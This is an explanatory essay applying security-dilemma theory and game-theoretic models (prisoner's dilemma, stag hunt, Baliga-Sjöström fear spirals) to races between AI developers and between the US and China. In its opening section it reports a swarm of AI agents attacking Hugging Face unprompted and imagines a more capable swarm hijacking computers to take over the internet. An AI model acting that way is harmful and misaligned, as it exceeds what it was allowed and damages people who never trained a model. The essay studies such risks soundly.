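# How Fear of a Rival's AI Development Changes the Incentive to Race

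## Races, fear and uncertainty: the basic ideas

Companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose how fast to go without knowing how fast their rivals will go. Suppose a company is about to train its next large model. Its engineers want two more months to test the safeguards and protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces; anyone who copies them has the model). The managers agree that the delay would help. But they also believe that a rival preparing a similar model will not wait, and that if their own company delays, the rival will have the better product and most of the customers by spring. So they start training at once, and the rival's managers may be reasoning the same way about them.

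A developer *races* when it gives up precautions it would otherwise take in order to develop AI faster and be first. It shows *restraint* when it develops at the pace it would choose if no rival were hurrying. That pace can be fast, so a company that would move just as quickly without competitors is not racing.

Two quantities affect the decision whether to race. The *first-mover advantage* is how much more the first to build a powerful AI system gains than the second. *Shared risk* is harm from hurried development that falls on every party, whoever caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives an example of shared risk. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months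 a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that damage would fall on people who had never trained a model.

Speed and safety compete because precautions use time, people and computers that could otherwise go into a better model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that by late 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its training and inference teams, to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, the company's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

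Some precautions do help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down, which then took an interest in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence, but the mechanism is plausible. If precautions generally helped companies compete, though, nobody would need to fear a rival who skipped them, and Amodei would have little need to ask for legislation, as he does in the same essay.

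### The security dilemma

The idea that fear alone can produce a contest is much older than AI. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to be safe. That makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst in turn. This cycle, called the *security dilemma*, can arise even if no group wants conquest, and it continues because none ever feels entirely secure.

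Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, worked out when the dilemma is mild and when it is severe. One of his examples is the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open. A fleet strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

An AI company that stays at the front for the sake of safety has a similar problem. Amodei thinks Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' practices if it leads, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) leads others to race too, and that the safety standards they copy are too low to make up for it.

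Jervis found two conditions that matter most. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis also asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on attacking forces. If fifty cents is enough, a state can answer a $100 million buildup with $50 million, the other side can answer that with $25 million, and the exchange dies down. If it takes more than a dollar, each response is larger than the last, and a state that waits for clear evidence of the other's plans may wait too long. Mistaken beliefs about which has the advantage can be as dangerous as the facts. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that attack had the advantage and felt pressure to strike first, but trenches and machine guns had shifted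 the advantage to defence.

AI is a general-purpose technology, useful for office work and biology as well as for war, so Jervis's question has to be adapted. The nearest counterpart is *decisiveness*, which is how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning the race. If a three-month lead only means having a slightly better product for three months, coming second does little harm. But if the leading model helps to build its own successor, a small lead may grow into a large one. Amodei believes that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI has been speeding up progress since about the summer of 2026.

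Between states, the extreme case would be an AI system that let one nuclear power disarm another. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this will happen. His argument appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. He argues that a disarming strike would be enormously complex and impossible to test in real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a government may still attack to stop a rival it wrongly believes is close to such a capability.

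Jervis's other condition is whether an observer can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Forts, for example, cannot be used to invade a neighbour. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, aggressors give warning by what they buy, and a treaty can ban offensive weapons. Jervis admitted that many cases are unclear. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

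AI does badly on this count because a model that finds flaws in software can be used both to repair them and to break in. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cites a report that Anthropic, a commercial company, had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

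Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds. In the worst, which he called "doubly dangerous", attack has the advantage and nobody can tell it from defence. In the best, which he called "doubly stable", defence has the advantage and everybody can tell the two apart. AI clearly doesn't allow attack and defence to be told apart, so it belongs either in the worst world or in a milder one where defence has the advantage. Which one depends largely on how decisive a lead in AI is, and nobody knows that yet.

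Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that even when defence is strong, a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove that it is peaceful, because all states adopt defensive weapons. He also argues that states can reveal their motives safely only if attack and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage. If he is right, an AI developer with good intentions should expect to give something up to prove them.

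### Three shapes the choice can take

How much fear matters depends on what each side would do without it. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side would most like to race while the other holds back, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and least of all to hold back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and get their third choice when they could have had their second. Fear has little effect here, because a company with these preferences would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. An actor that races whatever its rival does is a *committed racer*. Jervis notes that the case for racing weakens if the same players meet repeatedly with no known end, because each then has a reason to hold back as long as the other does.

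In the *assurance game*, both sides prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, including racing alone. Jervis explains it with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters will catch a stag if every man stays at his post. A man who leaves to chase a rabbit gets the rabbit, which he likes less than venison, and the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others do, but will leave if he thinks another is about to. An actor with such preferences, which races only if it thinks its rival probably will, is a *conditional racer*. Its *threshold belief* is the probability of its rival racing above which racing becomes its better choice.

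Here fear alone can lead a hunter to go for the rabbit, and that fear can grow, since a hunter who voices suspicion of his neighbour gives the neighbour a reason to suspect him. The threshold also depends on how badly a hunter fares if he holds back alone. Jervis observes that a starving hunter is likely to go for the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

Planners sometimes overlook the best outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build one. He did not mention the possibility that neither would.

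Restraint can also be the best choice whatever the rival does, if the shared risk is large and the first-mover advantage is small. A developer that expects to lose control of any system it builds in a hurry gains nothing by building one first, and adds its own risk of disaster to the rival's.

It is hard to tell which of these situations AI developers are in. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support international work on the means of slowing down together. Their statement is consistent with a stag hunt, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether a company would slow down once it was certain that the others had, which the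 statement doesn't show.

### Four things to be unsure of

An actor in this position may be unsure of its rival's intentions, its rival's progress, the danger of the technology and the size of the prize. Each has a current example:

- On intentions, China has called the American appeal for a slower pace a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports.
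- On progress, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from a newsletter on China and technology, puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, which is an estimate from outside.
- On danger, Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that this would take many years of slower development.
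- On the prize, some leaders may expect military supremacy from AGI, while Fearon thinks that even a state with a massive economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

The rival's intentions and progress are *private information*, which means the rival more or less knows them and can disclose them, hide them or lie about them. Nobody yet knows how dangerous the AI will be or how much the winner will gain, and both sides may be wrong about these in the same direction. A government has more reason to hold back if it expects more danger, and more reason to race if it expects a bigger gain. Two governments with identical views of each other could therefore still choose differently because they disagree about the danger or the gain.

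Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that uncertainty is the main danger. She expects states to miscalculate during a long period in which they cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed as the danger because fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Brundage's argument seems stronger, because Kreps's depends on transparency as well as speed, and developers in a race have good reason to hide what they have.

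### Two races at once

AI companies compete with each other, the United States competes with China, and people use each race to justify the other. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei described as "absolutely correct" the argument against American AI laws that "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead". He suggested using something like export controls to widen the American lead, for example to two years, and then perhaps spending six months of it on safety. Anthropic has also written that democracies must lead in AI.

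Governments can argue in the opposite direction. A country's lead in AI consists largely of its companies' lead, so a law that slows those companies seems to help the rival country. The Chinese government, seeing American companies rush to win customers, also cannot easily know that this is their only aim.

The link between the two races may be weaker than this suggests. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models and proven methods, and that without this they would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, and the gap might not change much. These figures are rough, but if they are close to right, competition with China is a weak reason to refuse every delay. Lifland accepts that a lead can allow time to slow down, but he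 thinks the American lead is far too short for the years of slowdown he considers necessary, so he wants a deal with China.

In early December 2026, some AI developers were slowing down while others were not. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Tech Trenches objected that no outsider could check this. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a repost of hostile commentary. Leading American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, and Washington and Beijing had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, was still asking for a law to limit the pace of development.

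## When fear of a rival makes racing the better choice

Whether fear should change a developer's choice depends on what the developer loses by coming second and how much danger it creates by rushing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include both factors in a model simple enough to work through by hand. They wrote the paper at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, with the United States and China in mind.

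### Two countries and one prize

Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between restraint, which means keeping to a baseline pace, and racing, which means accelerating and moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive a payoff A. The other receives a smaller payoff B from using AGI that its rival built first.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either races, both bear the shared risk c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and instability between great powers.

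Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. (The units mean nothing except in comparison with each other.) If both countries hold back, each expects the average of 100 and 40, which is 70. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The difference between winning and losing is 60, so the extra chance is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. Call this gain G. In symbols:

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

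The lone racer also brings c on itself, so racing against a restrained rival pays only if G is larger than c.

When c = 10, racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing brings 82 − 10 = 72 and holding back brings 70. If the rival races, racing brings 60 and holding back brings 48. Both countries therefore race and end up with 60, when they could have had 70 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and each country is a committed racer.

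Now take c = 15. The payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 70 | 43 |
| It races | 67 | 55 |

Here each country does best by copying the other. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and with these payoffs it is again a stag hunt. They put the boundary between the two situations at G = c. If Washington and Beijing both think the gain from being first exceeds the risk, they will race whatever they say to each other. If both think the opposite, restraint can last, but only if each can tell that the other is keeping to it.

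### How much fear is enough

A country on the stag-hunt side of the line needs to know how sure it must be of its rival. The RAND report doesn't calculate this, but its payoffs are enough to do so. (The arithmetic from here on extends the model and is not RAND's.)

Let q be the probability that the rival races. If the rival holds back, racing changes a country's payoff by G − c. If the rival races, the harm c will come anyway, so racing simply gains G. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

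(1 − q)(G − c) + qG = G − (1 − q)c

and this is positive when

q > 1 − G/c

The right-hand side is the threshold belief. With G = 12 and c = 15, it is 0.2, so a country that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-five chance of racing should race too, even though it would prefer that neither did. With c = 30, the threshold is 0.6, so restraint is still the better choice even if the country thinks its rival is as likely to race as not. With c = 10, the threshold is negative, so racing is the better choice however much the country trusts its rival.

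A country with no idea what its rival will do might set q at one half. It will then race if c is less than 2G, which is 24 here. So if c is between 12 and 24, two countries that both prefer joint restraint will still race because neither knows what the other will do, even with no evidence of bad intentions.

The threshold also depends heavily on G. If speed hardly affects who wins, so that x is 0.45, G falls to 3, and even a shared risk of 10 gives a threshold of 0.7. If speed almost entirely determines who wins, so that x is 0.1, G rises to 24, and a shared risk of 15 no longer prevents a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the loser's payoff, B, also lowers G. If B were 80, G would be 4. A credible plan to share the benefits of AGI would therefore weaken the incentive to race, even if the rivals trusted each other no more than before.

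Abraham and colleagues note that coming second might even be better than coming first if the second-place developer can learn from the leader's work. This may apply more to Chinese developers who keep up partly by studying American models than to American developers.

A reader should be suspicious of the formula because its threshold rises with c but never reaches 1. When c is 1,200, a hundred times the gain from racing, the threshold is 0.99. The formula therefore implies that a country certain its rival is racing should join a race towards almost any disaster, because the disaster is coming anyway and racing improves the country's chance of being first.

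### Whether a second racer adds danger

That conclusion depends on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list it among the limitations of their model. To relax it, let r be the extra shared risk when a second country joins the race. Racing against a racer now gains G − r instead of G, and as long as r is smaller than c the threshold becomes

(c − G)/(c − r)

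With c = 15 and r = 5 it rises from 0.2 to 0.3. With r = 13 it passes 1, which no probability can do. In general, if r and c both exceed G, restraint is best even against a rival that is certain to race. The running example then looks like this:

| Shared risk from one racer (c) | r = 0 | r = 5 | r = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | always race | always race | race only if q is below 0.67 |
| 15 | race if q is above 0.2 | race if q is above 0.3 | never race |
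| 30 | race if q is above 0.6 | race if q is above 0.72 | never race |

In the top right cell, racing is the better choice against a restrained rival but not against a racing one. This is the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. Fear of the rival has the opposite of its usual effect here, because a country that expects its rival to race holds back.

The size of r depends on how AI disasters happen. Suppose that each hurried developer has a 10% chance, independent of the other's, of causing a disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 150. One racer creates an expected loss of 15 for everyone. Two racers create a 19% chance of at least one disaster and an expected loss of 28.5, so the second adds 13.5, which is more than the 12 it gains by racing. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like this kind of harm, because it came from one company's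 systems and a second company running equally careless agents would have been a second source of danger.

If the first racer is already 90% likely to cause a disaster, a second racer with the same chance raises the overall risk by only nine percentage points. Someone who thinks a rival will almost certainly cause a disaster therefore has little reason left to hold back, and this pessimism can favour racing as much as optimism about the technology does.

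It may also be that only the first AGI matters, and that it is dangerous only if its builder hurried. A restrained country then has a 30% chance of beating its racing rival with a careful system, and it gives up that chance if it races. If a hurried AGI harms everyone by 40, racing adds an expected harm of 0.3 × 40 = 12, which equals the gain from racing. If the harm is greater than 40, restraint is best whatever the rival does. But this holds only if the restrained country has a real chance of winning. A country far behind can't prevent the disaster by being careful, so its r is close to zero.

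In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice under all of them. If one person starts to run, the others don't obviously become safer by running too.

### Is racing self-defeating?

People who think a race unavoidable and people who think it foolish mostly disagree about these quantities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it from four premises:

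- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing already or probably will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

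The premises make G very large. If losing the race meant subjugation, with a payoff of −100 instead of 40, G would be 0.2 × 200 = 40. Even with a shared risk of 30, the race would then still be a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down adds little safety, because researchers learn how to control powerful AI by working with it. If that is right, c is smaller than it looks.

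By contrast, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing could be self-defeating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view of the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because racing increases the threats of great-power war and loss of control. On this view, a state that races for its own security brings about the dangers it most needs to avoid.

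Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with AI at each level of capability before the next level arrives, so they should expect to have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level. Laws, treaties and institutions also take time to develop, and better models don't speed up that work much. A race could also bring in more money and people, some of whom would work on safety, but competition gives each developer a reason to use them for capabilities instead.

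They doubt that a short lead would win anyone the prize of domination. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI is at level 15 but not one whose AI is at level 29. A country that is behind can also steal the leader's model weights, since AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined state. The best objection is that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a huge one. They answer that such rapid improvement would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case nobody would have won.

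In the running example, suppose that a careful winner always controls its AGI, that a hurried winner sometimes doesn't, and that only a winner in control gets the first-mover advantage. Against a racing rival, hurrying raises a country's chance of coming first from 30% to 50%. If a hurried winner keeps control 60% of the time, the country's chance of both coming first and keeping control is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, the same as if it had been careful. If a hurried winner keeps control less often than that, hurrying lowers the country's chance of getting the advantage, even before counting the harm to everyone else.

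Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by scoring the four outcomes for each side. They begin with the scores that supporters of racing would give, which form a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because of doubts about decisive advantage. They raise joint restraint to 5 because it lets the two sides cooperate on safety research, inspections and common rules, and the result is a stag hunt.

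Before the last change, racing alone and joint restraint both score 3. A country then loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains a point if its rival races, so the slightest suspicion is enough to make it race. The case for a stag hunt therefore depends on cooperation bringing substantial benefits beyond the absence of a race. The two philosophers intend the scores only as a ranking, so the scores can't be used to work out how much fear a country should tolerate.

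They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, and their final scores still favour racing against such a rival (1 for racing, 0 for holding back). They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so. This is a good objection to treating q, the probability that the rival races, as fixed. If c = 30, the threshold is 0.6, so a country that puts q at 0.65 should race if its choice has no effect on the rival. It can then expect 44.2 from racing and 42.7 from holding back. But if racing would raise q to 0.9, the country can expect only 41.2 from racing, and holding back is better. The country's choice can affect the rival's only if the rival sees it in time to respond.

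They also argued in 2025 that no AGI race was under way yet, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved freely between companies and countries. It is now harder to say that companies aren't racing, given the pressure their employees described in *Pacing the Frontier*.

Roussel and colleagues make the boldest claim, which is that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a pausing winner has none. A safe win is worth 1, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be on the same scale. (RAND's c already allows for the probability, while C is the full harm if it happens.)

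For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where a small lead matters a lot, the formulas give two turning points for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do whatever the other does. Above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the turning points fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Their model also allows one state to be ahead. If the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, then for C between roughly 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader's advantage lets it be cautious, while the laggard sees its only chance to get ahead. So a large American lead might make restraint rational for the United States but not for China.

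Two features of the model favour pausing. A pause removes the risk completely, which is generous, and a state that pauses still beats an equally capable racing state about 18% of the time, which is odd for a state that has halted development. Without that chance, pausing alone would prevent nothing. The results also depend on the 15% risk from hurrying. If hurrying gave the same speed advantage at a risk of only 1%, the upper turning point would be about 170 instead of 8.9. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is mainly open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. These show that researchers and the public are worried, but not how large a president thinks C is.

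On almost every account here, both sides do better if both hold back than if both race, including in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side loses c by racing. It is much harder to show that racing is in nobody's interest whatever the rival does. That would require either that a second racer adds more danger than it gains in advantage, or that hurried winners often lose control of their AI. Both are possible, but nobody has measured either.

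### Danger that grows as the race goes on

So far we have treated the danger as fixed, but it changes as AI becomes more capable, and the game may change with it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his rivals were sure to join, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Conditional racers would give these answers, but a committed racer could have given them too, since neither answer was binding.

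In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve their technology at a steady speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. At each moment, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the chance of this rises or stays the same as the leading technology advances. In the basic version, the danger ends once both firms stop, and they keep earning from what they have built.

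A firm compares the percentage rate at which further development would raise its profits with the risk of disaster at that moment. While the growth rate is higher than the risk, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Later the risk is higher, and the firm would rather stop if its rival stops too. The same two firms can therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end up in something like a stag hunt. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk exceeds the rate of profit growth for two equally advanced firms, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

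Rivalry delays that point. In one example, a firm's own market grows at a rate of 0.3, and the danger starts at 0.2 and grows by 40% per unit of time. With no contest for market share, the firms stop at about time 1.0. With a moderately fierce contest, they stop at about 3.5. With the same contest but a starting danger of 0.4, they stop at about 1.7. In this version, a more dangerous technology always makes firms stop earlier.

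Fudenberg and Koh then consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. Stopping no longer saves a firm from the risk it already faces, only from the increase that further development would bring. Therefore, only growth in the risk can stop the race, however high the risk already is.

Suppose a firm earns 1 a year, discounts the future at 5% a year and faces a 1% yearly risk of collapse. Its future earnings are worth 1/(0.05 + 0.01), or about 16.7. One more step of development would raise its earnings by 10% and the yearly risk by one percentage point. That would reduce the value to 1.1/0.07, or about 15.7, so the firm stops. If the yearly risk were already 10%, the same step would raise the value from about 6.7 to 6.9, so the firm would continue. The firm expects to earn less in the future when it is already likely to collapse, so it loses less by adding to the risk. Fudenberg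 and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It resembles the case in which a rival has already made disaster for everyone nearly certain.

Which version fits AI depends on the kind of harm. If the worst that can happen is that developers lose control of a new system while building it, stopping development removes most of the danger. If the danger comes from existing models that anyone can copy and misuse, it will remain even after every developer has stopped. In that case, warnings that AI is already very dangerous could make developers less willing to hold back, while warnings about how much worse the next model would be could make them more willing.

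This assumes that firms notice quickly when a rival stops. If they take long enough to notice, racing until disaster becomes self-sustaining, because a firm that stops first falls behind for too long before the other responds. Both firms might still stop, but this isn't guaranteed. Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop makes the problem worse.

### Choosing again and again

AI developers can also go back to racing, and they repeatedly decide how fast to go. This makes possible the kind of restraint Jervis noted, in which each side holds back as long as the other does. This arrangement fails in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Neither side has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Even without a known end, the arrangement works only if both sides care enough about the future.

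AGI complicates this because building it ends the game, and nobody knows when that will be. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let p be the probability that a round passes without AGI. Both countries hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race for good. If ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace, their condition for restraint to last reduces to

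c > (1 − p)G

This is because a country that secretly starts racing gains an advantage only if AGI arrives in that same round, before the other responds, which has probability 1 − p. But it loses c no matter when AGI arrives, because both countries race from the next round onwards.

Even a committed racer can therefore have reason to hold back. With G = 12 and c = 10, racing was the better choice in a single round whatever the country believed, but with repeated rounds, restraint can last as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below 83%. With c = 3, the chance must be below 25%, which means that AGI must be more than four rounds away on average. A round is the time it takes to notice a rival's racing and respond to it. For restraint to last, AGI must therefore be more than a year away on average if a round takes three months, and more than four years away if it takes a year.

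Earnings before AGI arrives can change this result. Suppose again that c is 10, and that AGI is ten rounds away on average. Let joint restraint earn each country 6 a round, a joint race 5, and racing alone 8. Restraint then holds easily, because both countries earn more during the long wait if neither races. If joint restraint instead earns 5 and a joint race 6, restraint breaks down. A distant finish then works against restraint, because it means more rounds of lower earnings. This is a serious obstacle to restraint for companies that sell their newest models, although two racing companies may spend much of the extra income competing with each other.

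The threat to race in return must also be believable. If a second racer adds more danger than it gains in advantage (r greater than G), a country whose rival has started racing would do better to keep holding back. The rival may know this and race without fear of a response.

The Anh Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in models where developers copy whichever strategies have done well. Reciprocity, or taking precautions as long as the other side does, works when the end of the race is distant and fails when it is near. If developers believe that AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei thinks it has since the summer of 2026, each therefore has less to fear from being caught racing, because the race may be over before anyone can respond. As the chance of AGI in the next round approaches certainty, the condition for lasting restraint returns to c > G, and past good behaviour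 no longer helps.

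## Uncertainty about what the rival intends

So far, a country's estimate of the chance that its rival will race has been taken as given. But the rival faces the same choice, and its decision depends on what it expects the country to do. Two conditional racers, which would both hold back if they trusted each other, may race because neither can rule out that the other is a committed racer. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that under some conditions any such doubt, however small, makes a race certain.

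### How a small doubt spreads

In the model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Building has a downside, which may be expense, trouble at home or a leader's own reluctance. Each government knows the size of its own downside, which economists call its *type*, but only how likely each possible size is for its rival. A government gains a little if it alone builds, and loses much more if its rival alone builds.

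A few types of government, the committed racers, have such low costs that they build regardless of what the rival does. A government with a slightly higher cost would rather not build if its rival doesn't, but even a small chance that the rival is a committed racer is enough to make it build. A government whose cost is slightly higher again builds too, because it fears both committed racers and the governments that build out of fear of them. This chain can extend to governments that strongly dislike building.

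*Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) illustrates this with a story from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

To see how far the chain runs, take two AI developers. Let k be what a developer loses by racing, because of the precautions it gives up, and suppose that k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer that races alone gains m = 0.05. A developer that holds back while its rival races loses L. (These numbers are an illustration and not Baliga and Sjöström's, but the formula they lead to is a simple case of one that Baliga and Sjöström gave in *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011).)

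If the rival races with probability p, racing brings (1 − p)m − k on average and holding back brings −pL. Racing is better when

k < m + (L − m)p

Since k is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the share of developers with a cost below some number is that number itself. Both developers face the same choice, so p has to equal the right-hand side, which gives

p = m/(1 − L + m)

Take L = 0.9. Developers with k below 0.05 are committed racers, and they make up 5% of all developers. If only they raced, p would be 0.05, and racing would be better for everyone with k below 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.09. But if 9% race, it is better for everyone with k below about 0.13. The next two rounds of this reasoning give 16% and 19%, and the share eventually settles at 33%. The share that races depends on L and on how many developers are committed racers:

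| Loss from holding back alone (L) | 5% committed racers (m = 0.05) | 1% committed racers (m = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14% race | 3% race |
| 0.9 | 33% race | 9% race |
| 1 | all race | all race |

With L = 0.9, the chain stops because one developer in ten has a cost above 0.9 and would rather fall behind than race. The others know that such developers exist, so they have some reason to trust a rival. When L reaches 1, no such developers are left, and the chain continues until everyone races, however few committed racers there are, as long as there are some.

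Baliga and Sjöström call the general requirement the *multiplier condition*. Write F(k) for the share of types with a cost below k. The condition is that

F(k) × L ≥ k

for every possible k. This means that each type would race out of fear alone if every type with a lower cost raced. In the example F(k) equals k, so the condition holds once L is at least 1.

The theorem also assumes that even the most reluctant type would rather build than be the only side without the new weapons. If the multiplier condition holds, there is only one *equilibrium* (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own), however small the gain from building alone. In that equilibrium, every type builds. If the condition fails and the gain is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some types hold back.

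A small risk of aggression does not always cause a race. Suppose that L is 1 and that 5% of developers are committed racers, while all the others have costs between 0.6 and 0.8. A 5% chance of facing a racer sways only developers with costs below about 0.1, and only the committed racers have costs that low. Restraint can therefore last among the others, although a race is also an equilibrium if everyone expects one. The chain continues only if there are some developers at every step of the cost range, which means that the rival's attitude could be almost anything. A developer that is fairly sure its rival would hate to race can hold back despite a small chance of being wrong, but a developer with no idea about its rival may not be able to.

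The doubt also has to be mutual. Baliga and Sjöström show that if both governments know one government's cost, the chain doesn't spread.

Jervis thought that spirals of this sort happen partly because governments don't understand them, but the governments in this model race even though they understand the spiral perfectly. When L is 1 and 5% are committed racers, the share that races passes one half only in the fourteenth round of reasoning. Few people think that many steps ahead, so real leaders may avoid the spiral.

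AI differs from the model in two ways. In the model, the two sides' costs of racing are independent, but the cost of racing to build AI depends partly on how dangerous the technology is, which affects both sides. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold despite a common factor like this if the two sides still differ enough in other ways. They also assume that racing costs the same whatever the rival does. If the main cost is shared risk, joining a race may add less risk than starting one, and fear would then have a stronger effect than in the example.

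### What talk can do

Governments could tell each other that they would prefer not to race. This is *cheap talk*, a statement that a government can make or go back on without penalty. The obvious objection is that every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so a government committed to racing will also say that it would prefer not to.

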